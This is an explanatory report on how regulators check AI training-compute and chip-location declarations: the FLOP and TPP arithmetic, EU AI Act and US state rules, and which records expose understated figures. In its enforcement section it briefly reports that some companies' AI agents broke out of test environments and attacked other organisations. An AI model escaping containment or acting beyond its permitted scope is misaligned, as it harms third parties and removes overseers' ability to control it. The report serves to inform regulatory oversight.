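# How regulators check training-compute and chip-location declarations against company records

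## What companies declare and why regulators depend on their records

Several governments now regulate advanced AI through its computing power. Some laws apply to a model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. US export rules limit who may obtain the most powerful AI chips or rent time on them. Both kinds of rule depend on facts that the company knows and the government usually does not. Regulators therefore start with a declaration, which is the company's statement about its training compute or about the location and use of its chips. They check it mostly by comparing it with records, most of which belong to the company or to firms that do business with it.

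Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that it trained a new model with 8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is a fifth below 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

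Suppose a data centre in Malaysia tells its American supplier that 2,000 restricted Nvidia chips delivered in the spring are still in its racks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of AI chips, has an interest in whether this is true, but nobody from BIS has seen the racks.

### The basic terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers with decimal points, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

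Heim and Koessler work through an example using Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 1,000 of them for a year. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed. At 40% utilisation, meaning the workload achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed, a developer would need two and a half times as many chips or two and a half times as long.

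Total processing performance (TPP) is the number that US export rules use to sort chips. It works like the engine size on a car's registration papers, which settles how the authorities classify the car and leaves open how far anyone has driven it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

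TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the input numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, one of the thresholds for the strictest category. The A100, at 312 trillion, scores 4,992. BIS also adds up TPP across whole data centres. Its November 2026 rule on remote access lets a foreign data centre provide a Chinese company with up to 12 million TPP of computing power (about 2,400 A100s) without a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

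A bank runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check when it asks for a passport and a payslip before opening an account. A chip seller or cloud provider runs a similar check, asking who the customer is, who owns it, and how it will use the product.

An end-use check is an in-person visit, by or for BIS, to check, for example, that goods are where they should be and that their owner exists. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) divides these visits into pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications.

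Diversion means moving controlled goods to a place, user or use that the export rules or the licence do not allow. For example, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

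### Accuracy and completeness

A declaration is accurate if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the company had to declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a framework by Baker and colleagues for agreements between states, divides the checking in the same way. Inspectors confirm that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules, and separately establish that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use might be a whole undeclared cluster of chips, or a large undeclared job on a declared cluster.

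A declaration can match a company's genuine logs and still be too low. A developer might correctly report that its main training run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but leave out another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP it used on a rented cluster to generate synthetic training text. Recital 111 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward cumulative training compute. The total is therefore 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the Act's 10²⁵ threshold. An inspector who had only the main run's logs would find no false entries, because the missing compute was recorded elsewhere.

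The omission might be honest. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the field has no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

Completeness is the harder of the two to check because a missing record doesn't show that nothing happened. A log is evidence of a training run, and an invoice is evidence of a sale. But a company could lack a log because it ran nothing, because it ran something on another firm's servers, or because it deleted the file afterwards.

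To show from its records that it has not trained a model above some threshold, a developer has to account for all the computing in its data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this process, called compute accounting. The developer would verify every workload, show that none contributed to such a training run, and show that the workloads' FLOP add up to the data centres' total capacity.

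Comparing total declared compute with the compute the chips performed is a sound check, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates a practical problem. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator may declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The comparison would then leave 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained. The cause is innocent, but a gap that large could hide half of a threshold-sized run. The check also covers only the data centres on the list, so it would miss a cluster rented through another company.

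The Malaysian data centre raises the same difficulty, but with chips instead of computing operations. An inspector can confirm that the declaration is accurate by comparing 2,000 serial numbers with the invoice, but he can't tell from the racks whether it is complete, because the operator could have taken in another 500 chips through a different importer. To check that, he would need a list of every chip that entered the country, which Malaysia did not have. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, and he asked Washington to supply the names.

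Without records, a regulator also cannot act on a suspicion. Six days after acknowledging that some companies had shipped chips abroad, Johari said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of data-centre tenants doing so, and that he needed the shipping manifests before he could act. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* quotes him as saying, "We cannot simply accuse." He could know that the practice existed and still lack a record showing which firm had shipped chips, when, and how many.

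US rules address this partly by attaching consequences to missing information. BIS expects an exporter to obtain and keep records of the KYC checks that a foreign data centre has made on its own customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter has a red flag that it must resolve before going ahead, according to The National Law Review. Refusing a visit can also have consequences. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, a Commerce Department guide, warns that a company that BIS cannot verify may face closer scrutiny of its licence applications or a place on the Unverified List or the Entity List, two public lists that make it harder to buy American goods. These consequences do not prove that a diversion took place, but they give companies a reason to keep records.

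### Who holds which record

Companies produce most of the useful evidence in the records they keep to run their machines and get paid. No government agency produces an equivalent, so the regulator has little choice but to start with company records.

| Holder | Records it usually has | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training logs, code, model weights, data on chip utilisation | Little about its own runs, though it has the strongest motive to leave some out |
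| Cloud provider | Customer accounts, bills, chip-hours for each customer | What the customer computed, and its runs on other clouds |
| Colocation operator (rents out space and power) | Leases, electricity readings, entry logs | Who ultimately uses the chips |
| Chipmaker | Serial numbers, first buyer | Later resales |
| Distributor or exporter | Invoices, shipping papers, KYC files | What happens after delivery |
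| Customs service | Import and export declarations, manifests | Goods under a false description, or never declared |

Cloud providers matter more than their place in the table suggests, because they know how many chips a customer used and for how long. According to Heim and Koessler, one advantage of compute as a regulatory measure is that such outside firms can verify its use without disclosing proprietary details.

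Colocation operators are a weaker source. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that they may know little about the ultimate users, and that confidentiality agreements bind most data-centre operators in Malaysia. Until now, Malaysia had not required them to disclose customer data. It plans a law that would make data centres disclose only the imported chips that are under US export controls.

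Customs papers are the main record of chip movements that is held outside the industry, though companies fill those in too. Malaysian investigators intend to search manifests and declarations for any chips that left the country again, according to Johari in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*.

Limited funding is another reason regulators rely on the industry. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes BIS as short of funds and dependent on outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which she thinks would still leave a gap. She concludes that the most workable methods today have private firms do much of the checking alongside BIS.

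### Ranking evidence by independence

If the regulator has to rely on company records, it matters how much control the declaring company had over each one. The evidence below is ordered roughly from least to most independent.

1. The company's own statement. It costs nothing to write and is worth about that much by itself, except that a false one may be an offence.
2. The company's internal logs. Different systems write them automatically and they ought to agree with each other, so a convincing forgery takes work. The company still controls every copy.
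3. Its counterparties' records, such as a cloud provider's bill or a distributor's invoice. A false entry now has to match papers in somebody else's files.
4. Outside observation, for instance of electricity use or trade flows. The company can influence what an observer sees but does not write the record.
5. Physical inspection, in which the regulator's own people look at the chips.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* supports the bottom of this ranking, finding that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. The middle of the ranking is less clear, because a distributor that hopes for another order has reason not to look closely, and a counterparty with the same owner as the declarant is hardly independent. Some evidence also belongs to two levels. A BIS rule on chip exports to China in the Federal Register (2026) calls for independent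 third-party testing of the chip in the United States, but the exporter certifies that the testing takes place.

Independent records, such as electricity readings, can also lack detail. Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia's power ratings as 700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 watts for a B200, a newer and faster chip. A reading of 7 megawatts would therefore fit either 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, even before accounting for the processors, memory, networking and cooling that share the supply, or for chips that draw less than their rating. The reading might show that a hall is nearly empty, but it would not show that 300 chips were missing from an otherwise full one.

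An inspection visit can establish that 2,000 chips were in the racks on a Tuesday in June, but very little about what they computed in March. For the developer's 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the internal logs hold nearly all the detail, and the more independent evidence is mainly useful for checking whether the logs can be trusted. Visits are also expensive. Avellar would keep them for high-risk exports and use video walkthroughs more widely, but concedes that an operator can stage a video or generate one with AI. A regulator with a small budget will start near the top of the list, where evidence is cheap, and work down when something doesn't match.

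### Three regulators and the order of their work

BIS wants to know where controlled chips are, who is using them (including remotely), and whether a company from a restricted country is behind the user. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Malaysia as one of five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which is why the declaration about the racks matters to the US government.

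The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, wants to know whether a model's cumulative training compute has passed the threshold and whether the provider has met the duties that follow.

US state authorities want to know whether their state's frontier-AI law covers a developer and whether the developer's reports to the state are true. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it when he took office.

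The checks follow a natural order, whichever agency does them. For a compute declaration, the regulator obtains the training records, recalculates the figure from them, and then looks for training runs that the developer left out. For a chip declaration, it collects the sales, shipping and customer records, traces the serial numbers, and sends someone to count the chips. Signals from the chips may help to confirm their location between visits. If the companies' records are incomplete or contradict each other, the regulator can buy trade, ownership and technical data, or pay insiders, auditors and experts for information. Only then can it try to prove that a false or missing record broke the law, and ask for a penalty.

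## Obtaining records of training compute

The EU AI Act requires developers to tell the European Commission when a model crosses a compute threshold, and it lets the Commission demand the records behind a developer's compute figure. California and New York laws also set compute thresholds, but they don't require developers to report the figure. No US federal law appears to require it either.

### When a developer must notify the Commission

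*Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act bases its 10²⁵ FLOP presumption on a model's cumulative training compute. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left this figure unchanged. The Commission can change it through secondary legislation if better algorithms or chips make it outdated.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. The law firm Steptoe notes that this duty can arise before training ends, because the AI Office expects developers to plan their computing in advance.

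The developer in the earlier example used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its main run and 3 × 10²⁴ on synthetic data. If its managers approved both budgets on 2 March, they knew from that day that the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the notification was due by 16 March, even if the chips did not pass 10²⁵ until July. A regulator checking whether a notification was late therefore needs the training logs, to see when the developer crossed the threshold, and the budget papers, which are the only record of when it knew that it would.

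The developer files the notification through EU SEND, the European Commission's secure document platform, and must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission also publishes a list of the models it classifies this way.

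A developer that believes its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP does not notify the Commission. So unless the Commission asks, it may never see the declaration that most needs checking, one that puts compute a fifth below the threshold.

The Commission can avoid a dispute over FLOP by designating a model as posing systemic risk on the wider criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation would bring the model under the systemic-risk duties from then on, but somebody would still have to establish the training compute to settle whether the developer should have notified the Commission earlier.

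### The compute figure in the technical documentation

Even a developer that never notifies the Commission should have a compute figure on file. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation of how it developed the model and give it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ FLOP, one-hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. A model declared at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well above that guide figure.

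Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the computing resources used to train the model (the number of FLOP, for example), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

The energy figure can help check declared compute if it comes from electricity readings metered by someone other than the developer. But Annex XI lets a developer that does not know its energy consumption estimate it from the computing resources it used. An estimate made this way will match the declared FLOP even if the declaration is wrong, because both rest on the same compute figure. The AI Office would have to ask which method the developer used before giving any weight to the match.

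The Act also exempts free and open-source models from this documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. An open-source developer that wrongly places its model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold might therefore have no Annex XI file to hand over.

### Requests for information

The documentation states the total training compute but doesn't include the scheduler logs or cloud bills behind it. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. That is broad enough to include the logs and bills, as long as the Commission can explain why it needs them.

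Before the Commission requests information, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. The request states its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for their answers.

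A developer can be fined for giving incomplete information about compute, but the Commission can judge completeness only against the wording of its request. If the request asked for every training run, a developer that leaves out runs on a rented cluster can be fined, even if its other logs are genuine. A request for "the training logs of the model" would be easier to satisfy without mentioning the cluster.

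A more serious limitation of Article 91 is that it applies only to the provider of the model. The Commission cannot use it to demand a customer's bills from a cloud company or electricity readings from a data-centre landlord. It can ask the developer for its copies of those records, but then the more independent evidence comes through the firm whose honesty is in question. The Commission might ask the cloud company to confirm an invoice voluntarily, but a company bound by a confidentiality clause may decline.

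Sources differ on how binding the requests are. The article states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests the AI Office sent in August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, as opposed to models, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company is free to ignore, from requests that the AI Office makes by formal decision. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains this distinction but describes requests to model providers as legally binding. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an unanswered request leads to a new one, and a company that ignores the new one risks a fine. On any of these readings, a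 company takes a legal risk if it answers even the first request falsely, whereas if it doesn't answer, it may only receive a second request.

### Model evaluations and fines

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access through an API (the interface through which other software uses the model) or other technical means, including source code. A recital in the AI Act (European Union, 2024) envisages independent experts carrying out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf.

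Evaluations test what a model can do and are a poor measure of its training compute. Source code might confirm the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and perhaps the planned length of the training run. But two models of the same size can have very different training histories, and a finished model doesn't reliably show how much synthetic text another cluster generated for it. If a very capable model has a low declared compute figure, the Commission might have reason to ask more questions, though the developer may just have good algorithms.

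According to Mondaq, the Commission's powers over models do not include entering a data centre. Mondaq mentions on-site inspections and staff interviews only for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. It is unclear whether an inspector investigating the chatbot could also copy the model's training logs, and the developer would surely contest it.

Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is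 30% of its annual turnover.

### How the Commission has used these powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of this against model providers until 2 August 2026. In the year before that, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with the formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough.

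The restraint lasted about three weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv reported them on 26 August, so the earlier date is more likely.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. The first, on security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The second, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies and covered the summaries of training data that many of them had failed to publish. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*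 (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman gave the same two subjects on 1 September.

None of these accounts mentions training compute, but they are summaries, so the requests may have included a question about it. Mätzler writes that the requests show the AI Office expects providers to have checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria. A provider can hardly do that without calculating the FLOP used in training. But there is no public sign that the Commission has yet asked anyone to prove a compute figure.

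The follow-up is more instructive for compute than the first round. In early November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments during the summer and attacked other organisations. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission therefore asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

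The reports may all have been accurate, but the Commission couldn't tell whether they were complete. It learned of the gaps from news stories about hacked companies. An undeclared training run has no victim to complain about it, so the press is much less likely to expose it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the European Commission arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), from the French technology site KultureGeek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

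In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Compute use is one of their two examples.

### The state laws and the missing federal duty

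California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer that trained a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the European Commission but would not be covered by either state law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
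| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| What the developer sends or publishes | Notification to the Commission; documentation on request | Public safety framework; incident reports and risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Public safety framework; incident reports to the state within 72 hours |
| How the authority gets more | Article 91 requests, then an evaluation | Attorney General's general subpoena powers | Attorney General's general subpoena powers |
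| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 uses the threshold only to decide which developers the law covers. A covered developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not have to file the number of operations it used. Each developer works out for itself whether it is covered. If one undercounts its operations and wrongly concludes that it is not, the state would have to notice that it had not published a framework.

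The EU and California may also count training compute differently. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention generating synthetic data, which the EU's recital 111 counts. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the text it trains on. Its total under the EU's approach is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but in California it could argue for 9 × 10²⁵, which is below SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold. Both figures could come from the same accurate logs, so a regulator comparing a company's EU and California declarations should check the definitions before suspecting a false declaration.

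SB 53 penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how the developer manages it. A false compute figure isn't clearly either. California would probably find it easier to argue that the developer was over the compute threshold and had failed to publish its framework, but it would then need to prove how much compute the developer used, and it has no routine way of collecting the records that would show this. New York's Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements, but faces a similar problem with evidence.

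Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit duty, which would at least put somebody from outside the company in front of some of its records.

The United States came closest to a federal compute-reporting system with the 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to implement the order. It would have required developers to report quarterly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, and then to answer follow-up questions from BIS. The agency never finished the rule, and nothing similar seems to have replaced it. BIS can get records about chips in other ways, but those records concern who has the hardware and usually will not show how much training a developer did with it.

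### A model request for training records

Article 91 requires the Commission to specify what information it wants, so the quality of the answer depends heavily on how the request is drafted. A developer asked for "information on training compute" would probably reply with a number and two paragraphs of explanation. The request below is meant for the developer that declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A state Attorney General could use much the same list in a subpoena.

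1. An instruction to retain every record on this list, and to suspend automatic deletion. It should go out before anything else, because companies often delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months to save storage. Article 91 speaks of supplying information and does not expressly mention preserving it, so for the logs that disappear fastest the Commission would be safer asking for copies with a short deadline.

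2. An inventory of every run connected with the model, giving its dates, purpose, cluster and number of chips. It should include failed runs, small experiments, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, even where the developer thinks they don't count. The inventory is only another statement by the company and can't verify anything. Its use is that it commits the developer to a full list, which other records can then contradict.

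3. Scheduler logs. A scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to the chips in a cluster, and its log shows when each job started and stopped and how many chips it had. The regulator can compare the log with the inventory to find jobs that the developer left out. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, normally numbers jobs in sequence, so a missing block of numbers needs an explanation. The log won't show what a job called "test_14" was really computing.

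4. Chip-hours for each cluster and account. One chip-hour is one chip in use for an hour. These totals put a ceiling on the compute, since a chip cannot exceed its peak speed, and they show whether the jobs in the scheduler log add up to the total use of the cluster.

5. Token counts for each run. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, usually a short word or part of one. The count should include repeated passes over the same data, which a figure for the size of the dataset would miss.

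6. The model configuration, including the number of parameters and, for designs that use only part of the model for each token, how many are active at once. Together with the token counts it allows a separate estimate of compute that does not rely on the chip records. The two estimates should roughly agree. If they don't, something is missing from one set or wrong in the other.

7. Cloud contracts and invoices, plus the ledger entries for payments to every supplier of computing. The invoices test whether the developer used chips outside its own clusters. A dishonest developer could leave an invoice out of the bundle, but it would also have to alter its accounts, which its bank and its financial auditors may have seen. Computing that a partner or parent company provided free of charge would not show up here.

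8. Electricity readings for the halls that housed the chips, preferably every 15 minutes. Over 90 days that is 8,640 readings per meter, an easily manageable file. They can show whether a hall was busy in a week for which the inventory lists no runs. They can't distinguish training from serving customers, and a developer that rents its chips may not have them.

Suppose, for example, that the developer ran everything on A100s at 40% utilisation. Its declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 18 million chip-hours, and both the inventory and the logs from its own cluster show 18 million. An inspector with only those two items would find no discrepancy. The payments ledger, however, lists a second cloud company, whose invoices total almost 7 million A100-hours, enough for about another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

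The invoices do not show that the developer used those hours for this model. It may have used them to serve customers or to train a small model for another product. But the regulator can now ask what the developer used a particular cluster for in particular months. The developer has to answer in writing and can be fined if the reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If it says it used the hours to serve customers, the regulator can next ask for the second cloud company's job records for those months.

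## Recalculating a declared training-compute figure

A regulator can calculate training compute from the developer's records in two ways. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. The second uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how close they came to their peak speed. The two calculations use different records, so a developer that wants to understate its total has to alter both sets and keep them consistent.

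The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models and lets developers use either. It asks developers that notify it to give the figure to two significant digits (2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example) and to describe how they arrived at it. The description is more useful than the figure because the AI Office can use it to repeat the calculation and see which inputs matter most.

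### Calculating compute from the model

For most language models the formula is short:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A language model processes each token by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass, which ends with a prediction of the next token, uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. In training, the chips then compare the prediction with the real next token and work backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This backward pass uses about 4 FLOP per parameter, because each layer needs two calculations of the same size as the forward one, one for the adjustment to its own parameters and one for the error to pass back to the layer before it. Training therefore uses about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

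Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold.

Repeated passes over the same data can account for most of the token count. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all.

The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and so uses only some of the parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, its training would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth as much. A developer could make a dense model appear to fall under the threshold by describing it as a mixture of experts. The configuration file and training code would show how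 many experts the model has and how many each token uses.

Long passages of text cause a smaller error, because the formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier tokens in the same passage. For a model whose layers are 16,000 numbers wide, this work adds about 4% when passages are 8,000 tokens long and about two-thirds when they are 128,000 tokens long. A footnote in the guidelines sets out when developers can ignore this work, but it compares passage length with the number of parameters, which looks like a mistake. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which the guidelines cite for the formula, compares passage length with the model's width. Read literally, the footnote would let developers ignore the extra work for any large model, so an inspector should calculate a long-passage stage separately.

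### Calculating compute from the chips

The hardware formula has four inputs:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Suppose the developer trained the same 400-billion-parameter model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation the cluster performs 16,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It would reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after about 5.7 million seconds (66 days), using roughly 25 million chip-hours.

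Cloud bills show the chips and hours used, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is the least reliable input, because it usually comes from the developer's own measurements and people use the word for different things. Common monitoring software reports the share of time a chip was doing anything, which can be close to 100% in a run that reaches only 40% of peak speed.

The peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If a developer trained in 8-bit and measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but used the 16-bit peak in the formula, it would report about half the true total. The guidelines count operations equally at every precision, so moving to 8-bit doesn't reduce the compute a developer has to declare.

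### How records expose a false utilisation figure

Suppose the developer admits to the 25 million chip-hours that its cloud provider billed, but claims that the chips ran at 10% utilisation. The hardware formula then gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the model below the EU threshold without any change to the invoices.

Anyone who checks the declared compute against the parameter and token counts can see that the claim is false. With 400 billion parameters, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for only 3.75 trillion tokens. The developer must therefore also give a false token count or claim that the model has 100 billion parameters, and both are risky. At two bytes per parameter, a file of 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, and the developer can't shrink it because it contains the model the developer sells.

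Several records reflect the token count, including throughput logs, which show how many tokens the cluster processed each second. To process 15 trillion tokens in 66 days, the cluster must have averaged 2.6 million tokens per second, or about 165 per chip. At 10% utilisation, each chip would have processed about 41 tokens per second.

Checkpoints are saved copies of the model that let a developer resume training after a crash, and they normally include the number of training steps completed. If each step covers 16 million tokens, a run on 15 trillion tokens takes about 940,000 steps and a run on 3.75 trillion takes about 234,000. A checkpoint from step 900,000 could not have come from the shorter run, unless some of its steps covered far fewer tokens.

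A determined developer could rewrite the step numbers. One way to check them is to repeat a small part of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses partial re-running of declared workloads in a data centre that both sides trust. An inspector could pick a checkpoint, run the developer's code on the declared data for 1,000 steps, and see whether the result is close to what the developer saved at that point. In this example, the re-run would take about 27,000 chip-hours, a thousandth of the original run. The inspector could also measure utilisation directly. If the same code on the same chips reaches 40% during the inspection, the developer has to explain why utilisation was lower for 66 days.

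Electricity readings give weaker support. At their rated 700 watts, 16,000 H100s would draw 11.2 megawatts and use nearly 18 gigawatt-hours over the run. Chips that spend most of their time waiting for data should draw clearly less. But chips can also use a lot of power moving data while doing little arithmetic, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is difficult to tell workloads apart by power use when the operator is trying to deceive.

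The developer's plans may be the most useful documents for challenging its declaration, because they should include an estimate of cumulative compute made before the run. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies share expected training dates and FLOP before a run, publicly or with trusted partners. A government that received those numbers could compare them with the later declaration.

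A developer is very unlikely to have planned for 10% utilization. At that rate a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 263 days, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, sees economic reasons to avoid runs longer than about nine months. If chip-hours cost $2 each, the developer would have spent $50 million for a quarter of the computing it could have expected, and someone would have complained in writing.

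The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its examples, but a developer's lower figure may be accurate. Utilisation can be low in the first weeks on a new cluster, for example, or during reinforcement learning, when chips spend much of their time generating text. If utilisation really was low, the throughput logs will show few tokens per second and the checkpoints will be far apart in time.

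### The 30% error margin

Under the guidelines, a developer's estimate must be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30% of the figure it reports. The developer must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. A declaration of 9 × 10²⁴ for a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ is too low by a factor of four, which is well outside that margin.

The margin is a bigger problem for the developer from earlier sections that declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding 30% gives 1.04 × 10²⁵, so the model could be above the threshold even if the estimate is within the permitted error. The same is true of any declaration above about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

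Under the guidelines, the margin doesn't raise the threshold. The Act's presumption depends on how much compute a developer used, and even developers that expect to stay below the threshold have to monitor their use closely. A developer that knows it used 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP can't justify reporting 8 × 10²⁴ by saying the difference is within 30%. It will be hard to establish later what a developer honestly believed, so the AI Office should ask for the calculation, including the upper estimate, for any figure near the threshold.

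### What the total has to include

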